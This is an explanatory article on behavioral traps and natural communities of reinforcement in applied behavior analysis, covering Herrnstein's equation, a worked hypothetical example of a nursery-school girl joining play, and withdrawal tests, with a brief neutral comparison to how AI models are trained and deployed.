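# Behavioral Traps and Natural Communities of Reinforcement: Teaching Behavior That Its Environment Will Sustain

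## What does it mean to hand a trained behavior over to everyday life?

Applied behavior analysis is a branch of psychology that changes people's behavior by changing its consequences. Its practitioners often work with children, many of them autistic or with developmental disabilities, and commonly teach a useful behavior with rewards they supply themselves. Because they cannot supply those rewards forever, they look for consequences in ordinary life that will keep the behavior going after the teaching ends. They call the people and circumstances that regularly supply such consequences a natural community of reinforcement. A behavioral trap is a natural community that a learner can enter with one simple taught response, and that then maintains and extends the learner's behavior.

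A four-year-old spends her free time at nursery school alone at the edge of the room. Her teachers start praising her whenever she joins other children at play, and within a few weeks she joins them most mornings. But the praise must eventually stop, because the teachers have other children to look after, the girl will move to another school, and adults do not normally congratulate a ten-year-old for playing. If by then the other children have begun to give her things worth having, such as a turn on the tricycle or a part in the game, she may keep playing without the praise. Otherwise, she will probably go back to spending her time alone. Analysts aim for a handover, in which control over her behavior passes from the teachers' praise to the company of other children.

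### Basic terms

A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behavior it follows more frequent. If praise embarrasses the girl and she joins in less, praise is not a reinforcer for her, however kindly the teacher means it. Taking something away can also reinforce behavior. *Empirical Law from Science and Human Behavior*, an extract from a book by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, gives the examples of loud noise, very bright light and extreme cold. Removing any of them makes the preceding response more likely, just as presenting food does. When a child puts on a coat and stops shivering, the relief from cold reinforces putting on the coat. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, which people often confuse with punishment.

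Contrived reinforcers are consequences that a teacher or trainer arranges to change behavior, such as praise on a schedule or a token that a child can exchange for a toy. Natural reinforcers come from the everyday setting without the trainer arranging them. For example, when a boy throws a ball to a friend, the friend throws it back.

Extinction is the decline of a behavior when its reinforcers no longer follow it. If a boy rings a neighbor's doorbell to find a playmate and nobody is home day after day, he rings less often and eventually stops. Maintenance is the persistence of a behavior after the training that produced it has ended, as when the girl still joins games in June although her teachers stopped praising her for it in March.

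### Why trained behavior fades

Extinction accounts for much of the fading. The girl learned to join in because praise followed. When the praise ends, she joins in less unless something else reinforces it. How quickly this happens depends partly on how often the teachers praised her. If a child was praised every time, the change is abrupt when praise stops, whereas behavior that was rewarded only occasionally tends to resist extinction longer. *Choosing Wisely*, a guest article by Schumacher, Cloe and Shawler for the Association for Behavior Analysis International, lists occasional reward among the established techniques for this reason. Occasional reward delays the fading but does not supply a new reinforcer.

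Sometimes the behavior never appears outside training, because learners notice who rewards them and when. Schumacher and colleagues describe an experiment in which Redd and Birnbrauer taught children to play cooperatively with particular adults, but the children did not do the same with new adults. Meichenbaum and colleagues paid pupils for staying on task in the afternoon session, and the pupils' behavior in the morning session improved only once they were paid for it there too. Behavior does sometimes carry over without help. Kifer and colleagues taught negotiation techniques in one situation and found that learners used them in new ones. But a teacher cannot count on this, and behavior analysts use the term "train and hope" for teaching a behavior and then waiting to see whether it spreads.

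A trained behavior can also lose out to other behaviors that are reinforced more strongly. Stokes (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalled talking in 1971, as an undergraduate in Perth, with a friend who was training in social work and had experience with juvenile delinquents. Staff could readily change the young people's behavior inside a secure institution, but after release the new skills often went unused because the outside world offered many reinforcers for deviant as well as non-deviant ways of living. The anecdote is secondhand, but it adds a condition missing from the simple picture of extinction illustrated by the boy at the doorbell. A natural reinforcer for the trained behavior has to compete with the reinforcers for whatever else the learner might do.

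### Transferring control to natural contingencies

The conversation in Perth led Trevor Stokes to a research career with the American psychologist Donald Baer. In 1977 the two published a review, *An Implicit Technology of Generalization*, which became a standard reference in the field. Generalization here means that a behavior learned under one set of conditions also occurs under others. Stokes and Baer grouped existing studies by the method each had used to achieve this. They judged that perhaps the most dependable method was to transfer control of the behavior from the teacher to stable natural contingencies in the place where the learner would live. A contingency is a relation in which a consequence depends on an act. Schumacher and colleagues still describe the method as one of the most dependable.

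Stokes and Baer reached this judgment by reading the literature and did not run an experiment comparing the methods. Much of the case for it is logical. Other methods try to make the effects of past training last longer or reach further. With a transfer of control, those effects need to last only until the learner meets the new consequences, which then maintain the behavior. This argument holds only if the new consequences are stable. If the other children at the nursery lose interest in the girl after a week, the transfer will have sustained her behavior for only that week.

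Stokes and Baer added that this method hardly counts as programming generalization, because it is strictly a transfer of control. Suppose the girl, after praise in the classroom, joins a game in the park where no teacher is present. That first approach is generalization, since nothing in the park has yet reinforced it. Suppose the children then welcome her, and she goes back every afternoon for a month. By the end of the month, the other children reinforce her behavior in the park, as the teacher did in the classroom, and the classroom praise explains little beyond how she came to start.

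A teacher who thinks of lasting change as generalization will try to make her own training stronger or more varied, while one who thinks of it as a transfer of control will go to the park to find out whether the children there respond to a newcomer, and to what sort of approach.

### Arbitrary, contrived and natural reinforcement

All this assumes that we can tell natural reinforcers from contrived ones, and psychologists have drawn the line in different places. In a 1967 paper, Charles Ferster contrasted arbitrary with natural reinforcement. He called reinforcement arbitrary when nothing in the child's life currently maintains the desired behavior or anything like it, so an adult has to supply a consequence from elsewhere.

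Ferster held that arbitrary social reinforcement specifies the performance narrowly. Cold weather reinforces any act that gets rid of the cold, such as putting on a coat, going indoors or sitting by the stove, whereas a father who gives his son a biscuit for putting on the coat reinforces only that act. Ferster also held that what the child can already do has much less influence on the result when the reinforcement is arbitrary. A boy who cannot manage buttons can still get relief from the cold by walking out of the wind, but he gets no biscuit until he can put on the coat as his father wants.

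Ferster's contrast points to a risk in teaching a girl to join other children's games at nursery. Children accept a newcomer who brings a toy, copies what they are doing or starts digging beside them. If a teacher praises only the sentence "May I play with you?", the girl may say it clearly and often but learn nothing else that works on other children. Praising any approach that gets her into a game would better match what the other children will later reinforce.

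Skinner was more relaxed about contrived reinforcement and wrote a short paper on it in 1982. He needed it in his own laboratory, since natural consequences can be too weak to build a behavior. *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* explains that a pigeon pecking a key already feels and hears the peck, which may be slightly reinforcing. The experimenter adds food because it is plainly reinforcing to a hungry pigeon, which makes the effect easier to study.

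Schools have another reason to use contrived reinforcers. In a passage of *Verbal Behavior* reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner observed that instruction prepares students for contingencies they will meet later, so few natural reinforcers, if any, are available while they learn. A child sounding out her first words, for example, cannot yet read well enough to enjoy a story. Skinner therefore accepted contrived reinforcers as long as they were temporary. He wrote in *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society* that they "must be abandoned before the preparation is complete".

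Ferster's contrast concerns which behavior a consequence reinforces, and Skinner's proviso concerns when the trainer stops, so a teacher can satisfy one and violate the other. She might withdraw her praise on time but have taught a response too narrow to be useful in the playground, or she might praise every workable approach and never stop.

### The case of teacher praise

Praise is a good test of the distinction because it is hard to classify. It is also typical of what practitioners use. *On the Identification and Use of Social versus Nonsocial Reinforcers* cites a survey by Morris and colleagues in which 97% of clinicians said they used social reinforcers, compared with 99% for leisure items and 86% for food.

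On the strictest definition, a natural reinforcer is one that the act itself produces, like the click of the key when a pigeon pecks it. This excludes praise, but it also excludes a welcome from other children, because that depends on what they choose to do. The definition is therefore of little use to anyone who wants playmates to sustain a child's play after training ends.

Functional analytic psychotherapy is a talking therapy that draws on behavior analysis. In an account of it, the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes natural reinforcement as an authentic response to what the client does in the session. This description distinguishes a teacher who is delighted to see the girl playing from one who reads "good job" off a plan. Sincerity may well make praise more effective, but it doesn't affect whether the praise will continue, since the delighted teacher also stays behind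 when the girl changes schools.

A related idea is that the reinforcer should be part of the activity, as when a child asks for a toy and gets it. Pivotal Response Treatment, an intervention for young autistic children, relies on this kind of natural reinforcement. In *Social Validity of Pivotal Response Treatment for Young Autistic Children*, some autistic adults praised the use of natural reinforcement, while others objected that a child's access to fun activities should not depend on completing a task such as saying a word. This ethical objection also bears on handover to everyday life. The toy is an everyday object, but the contingency is wholly contrived, because an adult has arranged for the child to get the toy only after speaking. At home the same toy may lie on an open shelf, where the child can take it without speaking, and then it no longer reinforces speech.

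Another test of whether a consequence is natural is whether it existed before the trainer came. *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare* applies this test to unpleasant events. A shock that a trainer introduces so that an animal will learn to escape it is contrived. A keeper whom a tiger already fears is not, because the trainer can use the tiger's wish for distance without adding anything. By this standard, the nursery teacher's praise is natural if she has always praised children who play together, and contrived if she began last week because a consultant asked her to. The standard comes close to what a handover requires, but a handover depends on whether the consequence will continue after training. A teacher's long-standing habit of praise ends when she retires, while a school may make a consultant's scheme part of how all its staff treat children for years.

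The question left by these cases is whether the consequence will still follow the behavior after the trainer leaves. That depends on the particular behavior, learner and setting. Praise for sharing may be a dependable natural reinforcer in a nursery where every adult gives it unprompted, but it may be almost absent from a secondary school. Morris and colleagues found that clinicians usually tailored their social reinforcers to the individual client. This is sensible while the clinician is teaching, but it could make the handover harder if nobody else in the client's life knows that form of attention or has a reason to give it.

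Nobody can be certain whether the criterion is met until the trainer has gone, but a teacher can collect evidence beforehand by watching what other children do when the girl approaches them and no adult is near. A natural reinforcer does not have to be a good one. The reinforcers for deviant behavior that awaited the young people in Stokes's story after their release were natural in this sense.

### Training and deployment of AI models

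A similar question arises for artificial intelligence. The behavior of a modern AI model, such as a chatbot, depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that developers set by training. In one form of training, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make outputs like the highly rated ones more probable. The score works roughly like a contrived reinforcer. The training scores stop when developers deploy the model, meaning they release it for people to use. A child goes on learning after training ends, but a model's weights usually stay fixed during use, so a disposition (a stable tendency to act a certain way in a certain kind of situation) does not undergo extinction merely because the scoring has ended. However, developers often train the model further after release or train a successor,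 and they may draw on users' ratings and records of use. Deployment feedback is any consequence of a system's behavior in use that later changes that system or its successors. Where such feedback exists, one may ask whether everyday use will sustain what training produced in an AI model, just as the nursery teachers must ask about the girl.

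## How does a behavioral trap work?

Donald Baer and Montrose Wolf set out the idea of a behavioral trap in 1970, in *The Entry into Natural Communities of Reinforcement*. They compared it to a mousetrap. Without a trap, a householder needs great patience and very quick hands to catch a mouse. With one, he needs only to leave cheese where the mouse will smell it, which is easy for the mouse to do, and the trap then catches it. Baer and Wolf concluded that a little control over behavior can produce a large and lasting change if the environment already contains something that will sustain the change. The comparison is imperfect because a child, unlike a trapped mouse, can walk away from a game whenever something else is more rewarding.

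### From the entry response to new skills

In a nursery school, children reinforce each other's play all day by passing the ball, laughing and handing out parts in a game. The girl at the edge of the room receives almost none of this because she does nothing for the others to respond to. Her teachers therefore begin with an entry response, the taught behavior that first brings her into contact with the natural community. She must already be able to do it or learn it quickly, and the other children must be likely to respond to it. Holding out a toy to another child may meet both conditions. An entry response can also be nonsocial, such as the use of outdoor play equipment that Buell and colleagues (1968) reinforced in a preschool child. Later writers on classroom traps also consider the "bait" that attracts a learner.

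The teachers reinforce the entry response until the girl makes it often enough to experience the other children's reactions. If she enjoys those reactions, they reinforce her staying. After a few minutes in the game, she gets a turn on the tricycle, and she stays longer to wait for another.

The other children then begin to teach her things the teachers never planned. Shaping is building a skill by reinforcing closer and closer approximations to it, and children do this to each other without meaning to. They shout at a newcomer who grabs the tricycle and give it to one who waits. Once the girl can wait, they let her into games that depend on taking turns, where she has to learn to keep to a role or lose without crying. Baer and Wolf expected the community to do this further teaching once the teachers had brought her into it.

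Baer and Wolf illustrated the account with a preschool study by Ingram. Teachers primed the other children to interact with a child and reinforced the interaction that followed. Later, the level of interaction stayed high whether or not the teachers kept reinforcing it. This loss of control, which would count as a failure in most reinforcement experiments, suggested that the teachers' reinforcers were no longer needed because the other children were now supplying their own.

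The result fits the account well, but it does not show directly what the other children were doing. Occasional reinforcement delays extinction, sometimes by a great deal. Skinner's article *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* describes a pigeon that was used to pecking 900 times for each delivery of food. After the experimenters disconnected the food, the bird pecked 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours. A child's play could likewise outlast the teachers' attention for a while even if the other children gave her little attention.

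### Herrnstein's equation

Baer and Wolf described the trap in words. Researchers can use an equation from the animal laboratory to work out when a trap would hold a learner.

The psychologist Richard Herrnstein began with pigeons that could peck either of two keys. Pecks on each key produced food at irregular intervals, up to 40 times an hour across both keys, and he varied how much of the food came from each. The birds divided their pecks in nearly the same proportions as the food, so a key that supplied three quarters of the food received about three quarters of the pecks. In *On the law of effect*, Herrnstein (1970) concluded from this and other experiments that the absolute rate of any response is proportional to its share of the reinforcement.

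The rule also applies when an experimenter offers only one key, because the bird can always do something else, such as preen or look around. Suppose that a learner can make at most k responses an hour. Let B be the rate of the behavior of interest, R the reinforcers an hour that it produces, and Re the reinforcers an hour that the learner gets from everything else. If the behavior's share of the possible responding equals its share of the reinforcers, then B/k = R/(R + Re), which rearranges to

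B = kR/(R + Re)

In a textbook chapter, Pierce and Cheney call this the quantitative law of effect. If k is 60 and both R and Re are 20, the learner responds 30 times an hour. Doubling R to 40 raises the rate to 40, and doubling it again to 80 raises the rate only to 48, so each increase adds fewer responses than the one before. Raising Re from 20 to 40 while R stays at 20 cuts the rate from 30 to 20, although the behavior is reinforced as often as before.

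That dependence on Re matters most for traps. McDowell (1982) explained it to therapists in *The Importance of Herrnstein's Mathematical Statement of the Law of Effect* by contrasting barren environments, where a little reinforcement supports a lot of behavior, with rich ones, where the same amount supports much less. Re includes reinforcers that arrive whatever the learner does, so an adult who sits down to comfort the lonely girl at the edge of the room adds to Re and may make her less likely to join the others.

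Much of the evidence that the equation applies to people comes from laboratory work by Bradshaw, Szabadi and Bevan, who paid volunteers at irregular intervals for pressing a button. McDowell reported that the equation accounted for 89% to 99% of the variation in pressing in 20 sets of human data. When the volunteers had two buttons and payments for the first stayed at 70 an hour, they pressed the first button less as payments for the second rose from 5 to 211 an hour.

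There is less evidence from ordinary settings. McDowell fitted the equation to data on an 11-year-old boy who scratched himself while his family watched television and reprimanded him for it. The fit was almost perfect, but the data came from only four observation periods, and a curve with two adjustable numbers can pass close to four points fairly easily. More scratching would also tend to bring more reprimands, whatever effect the reprimands had on the boy.

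In a study by Sajwaj, Twardosz and Burke, a boy began talking more with other children after his teacher stopped reinforcing his conversation with her, although nobody had deliberately changed how the children responded to him. McDowell attributed this to the loss of a competing source of reinforcement, which meant that the reinforcement he got from other children made up a larger share of the total. The boy may also have had more time for them.

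### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a girl can approach other children at most 60 times an hour, so k = 60. The other children ignore her until she makes at least 10 approaches an hour, because below that rate they don't think of her as someone who plays. Once she reaches that rate, they give her an average of half a reinforcer per approach. During training, a teacher adds 20 contrived reinforcers an hour.

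Suppose first that the yard has few other reinforcers, so that Re = 20. At the start only the teacher reinforces the girl's approaches, and the equation gives 60 × 20/(20 + 20) = 30 approaches an hour. This is above 10, so the other children start to respond and add 15 reinforcers an hour. With R now at 35, her rate rises to about 38. The children then respond a little more often, and her rate rises again. It settles at 40 an hour, where the teacher and the children each supply 20 reinforcers an hour.

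When the teacher stops, R drops from 40 to 20 and the girl's rate falls to 30. The children now give her only 15 reinforcers an hour, so her rate falls further, to about 26. Each drop is smaller than the last, and the rate settles at 20, where the children's 10 reinforcers an hour are just enough to support it. She approaches others half as often as in training, but she continues without the teacher.

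Now suppose the yard has a sandpit and a box of puzzles she loves, so that Re = 35. With the same training, her rate settles at 30. After the teacher stops, it falls to 18, then about 12, then about 9. At that point the other children stop responding and her approaches fade to zero.

The table gives these results with four others, all rounded to whole numbers.

| Competing reinforcers an hour (Re) | Contrived reinforcers an hour | Approaches an hour in training | Approaches an hour after training |
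|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 35 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 20 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 29 | 20 |
| 24 | 20 | 37 | 12 |
| 26 | 20 | 36 | 0 |

### Getting in and staying in

In the sparse yard, three contrived reinforcers an hour produce about 8 approaches, and the other children never respond. Four produce 10 approaches, after which the other children start to respond and their responses raise the rate to about 29. A teacher who stopped at three might conclude that praise hardly works on this girl, or that the other children don't like her, when one more reinforcer an hour would have changed the outcome.

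Because of the threshold, the girl's history also matters. Without any praise, a girl in the sparse yard who makes 5 approaches an hour will drift down to none, while one who makes 15 will drift up to 20. The two girls could have the same temperament and the same classmates and still end up at different rates because they started at different rates. The teacher needs to get the girl past the threshold only once.

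After that, the amount of praise does not affect her final rate. When training is over, R is half of B, and substituting this into the equation gives B = 60 − 2Re for any rate above zero. The contrived reinforcers do not appear in this formula. With Re at 20, the girl ends at 20 approaches an hour whether the teacher gave her 4 reinforcers an hour or 20. With Re at 35, the formula gives a negative number, which means the other children cannot support any rate of approach. Even if the teacher praised nearly every approach in the well-stocked yard, about 35 an hour, and raised the girl's rate to 36, it would fall to zero after training ended.

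For the girl to go on making at least 10 approaches an hour, Re can be no higher than 25. The table's last two rows describe yards just below and just above this limit, which differ by only two competing reinforcers an hour. During training, contrived reinforcers support the behavior in both yards, and the girl makes about 37 approaches an hour in the first and 36 in the second, a difference that no teacher would notice. After training, she makes 12 an hour in the first and none in the second.

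A teacher can try to reduce competition when there is too much of it. McDowell suggested taking reinforcers that other activities already supply and making them depend on the desired behavior, which both lowers Re and raises R. In the well-stocked yard, the teacher might keep the puzzles indoors and put out a seesaw, which needs two children. The seesaw remains effective without her praise, but only while someone keeps choosing equipment this way, because the competition returns if her successor puts the puzzles back.

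The teacher can also change how the other children respond. If they gave the girl 0.8 reinforcers for each approach instead of 0.5, she would still make about 16 approaches an hour even with the puzzles in the yard. The teachers in Ingram's study primed the other children and reinforced interaction, so they may have changed how the community responded as well as what the child did.

### What the model leaves out

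The example assumes that the reinforcers the girl gets from other children rise in proportion to her approaches. But Staddon (1977), in *On Herrnstein's equation and related forms*, pointed out that Herrnstein proposed the equation for interval schedules. On these schedules, food becomes available after a certain time has passed, and responding faster brings little or no extra food. Applying the equation to playmates who reward each approach therefore extends it beyond its original conditions. Staddon also found the equation well supported by data but considered its theoretical basis uncertain.

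The feedback in the example does have some support, though. Herrnstein's paper, which appeared in Portuguese as *Sobre a lei do efeito* (2008), discusses two pigeons that Ferster and Skinner moved from an interval schedule to a ratio schedule, on which food depends on the number of pecks. The average number of pecks per food delivery stayed the same, but one bird sped up and the other almost stopped. Herrnstein explained that on a ratio schedule a small rise in pecking brings more food, which strengthens pecking further, while a small fall brings less food, which weakens it further. Two birds are a small sample, but they show that the same arrangement can lead to opposite results.

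The girl may also need to exceed the threshold by more than the example implies. In an experiment by Herrnstein and Morse, pigeons could earn food every 15 minutes and pecked more than 300 times on average for each delivery. The experimenters then also required a minimum number of pecks. A minimum of 40 visibly slowed both birds, and at the highest minimum, 240, one of them virtually stopped. Herrnstein noted that pecking varied so widely between intervals that even a low minimum sometimes made a difference. Similarly, a girl who averages 20 approaches an hour will have some mornings when she makes only 8. If the other children lose interest on those mornings, she could drop out of the trap even though her average should be high enough to keep her in it.

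The worked example also leaves out satiation, because it treats the girl's interest in company as fixed. A child who has played with others all morning may want to be alone, however warmly they welcome her. Skinner described a pigeon whose desire for food changed with the rate at which food arrived. The bird earned food only if it waited at least three minutes between pecks. If it was getting slightly too little food, hunger made it peck faster and earn even less. If it was getting slightly too much, it slowed down, earned more and was eventually too full to continue.

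The equation includes the number of reinforcers per hour but not how soon each one follows the behavior. A smile comes at once, but a birthday party invitation may come a week after the kindness that earned it and do little to reinforce that kindness. McDowell acknowledged that the equation also treats all kinds of reinforcer alike, and that some do not compete in the simple way it requires. For example, giving an animal more free water may make it eat more. Similarly, a new ball might draw the girl toward the other children even though she also enjoys it alone.

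The model also leaves out the girl's history of reinforcement. It predicts her response rate only from the reinforcers she is getting now, so two girls with the same rate and the same surroundings should respond identically when the praise stops. Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, argued that response rate and resistance to disruption are separate. They compared response rate to the velocity of a moving body and resistance to change to its mass, which they argued reflects the history of reinforcement in a particular situation. A girl who has had many good mornings in the yard might therefore keep trying to join in through a bad week that would make another girl stop.

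The example also assumes that the other children's response stays constant, although Baer and Wolf expected the community to develop the learner's skills. If the girl learns to take turns and suggest games, each approach should bring her more reinforcers. In the well-stocked yard, this improvement during training could raise the children's response from 0.5 to 0.8 reinforcers and turn a failure into a success. The length of training would then matter because it would give the other children time to teach her, even though the formula does not include the number of contrived reinforcers. But the response can also fall, because children leave, quarrel and form closed groups. A girl whose playmates move away may fall below the threshold again.

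## How can we tell that everyday consequences have taken over?

The worked example uses invented numbers, so we know in advance in which yards the girl will keep playing with other children. A real teacher does not know how often the other children reward an approach or how strongly the sandpit competes with them. While adults are still praising the girl for playing with others, her play can look the same whether or not it will last. To find out, the teacher has to stop praising her and watch whether she keeps playing with them.

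### The withdrawal test

In a withdrawal test, a teacher or researcher stops the contrived reinforcer and records whether the behavior falls. The test comes from the reversal design, a standard experimental design in which researchers measure a behavior before treatment, during it, after removing it and often again after restoring it. If a boy's time on task rises with praise, drops without it and rises again when it returns, praise is very probably the cause, because otherwise all three changes would have to be coincidences.

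A teacher who hopes for a trap instead wants the behavior to stay up at the third stage, when she stops the praise, as the child's interaction did in Ingram's study. A fall shows that the contrived reinforcer was still helping to maintain the behavior. But if the behavior stays up, that shows only that it does not need the praise at present, and several things besides the company of other children could explain this. The praise may never have had any effect, so the teacher first needs evidence that it raised the behavior.

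The rate of a behavior can fall even when the trap has worked. In the sparse yard of the worked example, the girl's rate halved after the praise ended, yet the other children kept her playing. A teacher therefore needs to know whether the rate stops falling, and at what level.

That can take a while. Consider again the two yards on either side of the limit, with 24 and 26 competing reinforcers an hour. Suppose the girl and the other children adjust to each other in rounds after the praise ends. In each round, the children respond to her latest rate of approach, and she then changes her rate to suit their response. Herrnstein's equation gives the following rates, rounded to whole numbers.

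| Rounds since praise stopped | Approaches an hour, 24 competing reinforcers | Approaches an hour, 26 competing reinforcers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 36 |
| 1 | 26 | 24 |
| 3 | 18 | 16 |
| 5 | 15 | 13 |
| 10 | 13 | just under 10, then none |

Until the tenth round, the yards differ by no more than about three approaches an hour, and many children vary more than that from one morning to the next. Then the girl in the second yard falls below 10 approaches an hour, the other children stop responding, and she stops approaching them. If a round takes a morning, a teacher who tests for one school week will see both girls' approaches falling and cannot reliably tell which girl will still be playing in a month.

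### One child, two results

In their 1968 study, Buell, Stoddard, Harris and Baer ran withdrawal tests on two kinds of behavior at once. They worked with a three-year-old preschooler who was behind in both motor and social skills and hardly used the outdoor play equipment. Her teachers decided to reinforce her for using it, partly for the exercise and partly because it would bring her into contact with other children.

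Observers followed her for 50 days, noting which behaviors occurred in each 10-second interval of the observation period. The resulting percentages describe how much of the time she was doing something, not how often she started. At first she used the equipment in about 2% of the intervals, or a little over half a minute in half an hour.

Praise cannot reinforce something a child almost never does, so the teachers also used priming, or getting the behavior started, for instance by helping a child onto a piece of equipment. With both, the girl's equipment use rose to nearly 70% of the intervals, or about 21 minutes in half an hour.

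Twice during the study, the teachers ran a probe, a short period in which their praise no longer depended on her using the equipment. Her equipment use fell sharply in the first probe, recovered when the teachers made praise depend on it again, and fell sharply in the second. Meanwhile, the ways she touched, talked to and played with other children continued to develop.

Her use of the equipment therefore still depended on the teachers' praise. Whatever pleasure the three-year-old got from the swings and ladders was too weak to keep her using them without it.

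Her social behavior probably did not depend on the teachers in the same way. If it had lasted only because she was slow to notice that the praise had changed, or because fine weather kept her lively, her equipment use should have lasted too, but it collapsed. The comparison is imperfect because the teachers had praised equipment use directly, while they could have praised her social behavior only by accident, when she was talking to someone on the climbing frame. Occasional reward can make a behavior slower to fade.

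Buell and colleagues inferred that the other children were reinforcing her social behavior, but they did not measure how those children responded to her. The three-year-old may also have become more sociable over the 50 days because she was getting older and the strangers around her had become familiar. With one child and no comparison group, the study cannot show how much of the change would have happened anyway. The probes make it unlikely that the teachers' praise was maintaining her social behavior from day to day, but they are much weaker evidence of what was maintaining it.

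Even so, the study helps clarify what a trap has to preserve. The entry response failed the test twice, but the trap may still have worked, because a child who knows the others can walk over and talk to them without climbing on anything first. The teachers had to keep praising her if they mainly wanted her to develop her motor skills, but they might have been able to stop if they mainly wanted her to have company. Short probes could not show whether her friendships would last a whole term away from the equipment.

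### Other reasons why behavior persists

Besides a trap, the most familiar explanation is that the girl's behavior is extinguishing slowly after occasional praise, because for a time it will look just like behavior that other children are maintaining.

Koegel and Rincover found a less obvious rival explanation in *Research on the difference between generalization and maintenance in extra-therapy responding* (1977). In their first experiment, they recorded children's responses continuously, both in therapy and in another setting. One child never carried the trained response over to the other setting, while the others did but didn't keep it up. Koegel and Rincover concluded that generalization and maintenance are separate, and a child can have trouble with either one.

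In their second experiment, they found two conditions that affected how long the children kept responding outside therapy. One was whether the therapist had reinforced only some of the responses during treatment. The other was whether the new setting contained noncontingent reinforcers, which arrive whatever the child does.

The effect of these free reinforcers is puzzling because in Herrnstein's equation they are part of Re, the reinforcement from everything else, so they should reduce the trained behavior. Perhaps they make the new place resemble the therapy room. A child who learned to answer questions in a room where sweets appeared may keep answering in another room where sweets appear, even if the sweets no longer depend on the answers.

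Nevin and Grace offered a more general answer in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*. They argued that the rate of a response depends mainly on the relation between the response and the reinforcer, whereas its resistance to change depends mainly on the relation between the reinforcer and the stimulus situation in which the response occurs. If so, reinforcers that a girl receives in a yard regardless of what she does could make her approach others less often, yet make her approaches harder to disrupt. Her persistence would then be evidence that reinforcers occur in the yard, but not that her approaches produce them.

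Accidental reinforcement is another possibility. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* describes an experiment in which Skinner gave pigeons food at fixed times, regardless of what they did. Individual birds developed odd habits, such as turning counterclockwise, tossing their heads or stepping from side to side. Skinner proposed that food had happened to arrive just after a movement and reinforced it, so the bird was more likely to be making that movement when food next arrived.

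Skinner's explanation complicates a common way of running the withdrawal test. Researchers often keep praising the child but stop making the praise depend on the behavior, because a child who suddenly gets no attention may be upset, and her behavior may decline for that reason alone. But if a teacher praises a girl every five minutes whatever she is doing, some of the praise will come just after her approaches and may keep them going. In the preschool study, any attention the girl still received during the probes did not keep her on the equipment, so accidental reinforcement must have had little effect there.

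Practitioners use some of these effects on purpose. Binghamton University's *Promoting Generalization*, a handout for people who teach children, cites Koegel and Rincover in recommending intermittent reinforcement during training and occasional noncontingent reinforcement in the new setting. This is reasonable advice for someone who wants a skill to last until natural reinforcers can act on it. But if a teacher follows it and then stops praising to test for a trap, the result will be harder to interpret, because she has strengthened two of the main alternative explanations for why the behavior continues. She can remove the noncontingent reinforcers before the test, but she can't undo the history of intermittent praise, so she has to wait long enough for its effects to wear off.

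The teacher's presence may also keep the behavior going. Children may cooperate only around particular adults, as in Redd and Birnbrauer's experiment, so a teacher who has stopped praising but still stands by the fence may be prompting the girl to play. She could leave the yard and ask a colleague whom the girl does not associate with praise to record the play. In some published follow-ups, however, the experimenter was still present.

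### Five forms of evidence

All these rival explanations can remain possible after a withdrawal test, because it tests only the reinforcer that the teacher controls. Showing that other children now reinforce the behavior also requires studying what those children do. Baer returned to the subject with Rowbury and Goetz at a 1975 symposium on child psychology in Minnesota, five years after he and Wolf had introduced the idea. Their paper was titled *Behavioral Traps in the Preschool: A Proposal for Research*.

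Kohler and Greenwood wrote in 1986 that analysts still understood traps too poorly to rely on them to support a behavior after a program ended. They described five forms of evidence that could identify a natural contingency of reinforcement, with examples from published studies. Behaviorist Book Club's *Toward a technology of generalization*, a web summary for practitioners, gives a simplified list of the five. The summary credits the paper to the wrong authors, so its list may also differ in detail from the original, but the items make sense as a sequence in which each removes a doubt that the earlier ones leave.

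Before any treatment, the behavior and the supposed natural reinforcer should occur together. A teacher might notice that other children hand the girl a toy or make room for her on the rare mornings when she approaches them, but seldom do so otherwise. If they ignore her approaches, or are just as kind when she sits alone, the teacher has picked the wrong consequence or the wrong children. The teacher can check this just by watching, but a link found this way may have an outside cause, such as sunny weather that makes everyone more sociable.

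The girl's behavior and the other children's answers should still occur together after treatment ends. During training, adults can create this link by prompting the children to answer her or by giving her attention that draws them over. If the children keep answering her after the adults withdraw, the adults' prompts are not producing the answers, but the girl may still be indifferent to their answers.

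To address that doubt, an experimenter has to show that the natural consequence can increase the behavior by itself. The experimenter might arrange for classmates to respond warmly whenever the girl approaches them, while adults give no praise or tokens. If she then approaches more often, her classmates' response is a reinforcer for her. It could still be one of several, and it might not be the one now keeping her in the game.

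The behavior should also decrease when the natural consequence stops. This repeats the withdrawal test, but removes the other children's responses instead of the teacher's praise. If the girl's approaches drop, neither lingering effects of the old praise nor any pleasure she takes in approaching people for its own sake was enough to sustain them.

A single drop in the behavior could be due to a cold or a quarrel at home, so the final evidence is that the behavior recovers when the natural consequence returns. If an experimenter can lower and raise how often the girl approaches her playmates by changing only what they do, the evidence is about as strong as a study of one child can provide.

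Few teachers would want to collect all of this evidence, since removing the natural consequence means asking children to ignore a classmate who has only just learned to approach them. A teacher can sometimes learn something similar from ordinary events, such as a week when the girl's usual playmates are away, but can't control what else changes at the same time.

Researchers have less difficulty when the spontaneous behavior is schoolwork. Kohler and Greenwood (1990), in *Effects of collateral peer supportive behaviors within the classwide peer tutoring program*, studied an elementary school class in which pupils tutored each other in spelling. Three pupils added tutoring behaviors of their own to the ones they had learned. Using a multielement design, which alternates conditions across sessions, the researchers found that these additions improved academic work. The experiment did not test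 whether a playmate's welcome sustains play, but it shows that researchers can experimentally test the effect of something children do unprompted.

### Counting what other children do

The two forms of evidence based on observation need careful counting. *Calculating contingencies in natural environments* (2009) distinguishes contiguity, contingency and dependency. Contiguity means that one event closely follows another. Contingency, in the statistical sense used here, means that the event is more likely after the behavior than at other times. Dependency means that the behavior actually produces the event.

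To see whether a girl's approaches lead other children to speak to her, an observer can compare how often they speak to her after an approach with how often they do otherwise. Suppose the observer watches her for half an hour in 180 ten-second intervals. She approaches another child in 20 of them, and after 12 of those, or 60%, a child speaks to her in the next interval. If a child also speaks to her after 96 of the other 160 intervals, that rate is 60% too, and her approaches make no difference. If a child speaks to her after only 16 of the 160, the rate is 10%, and she is six times as likely to be spoken to when she has just approached someone.

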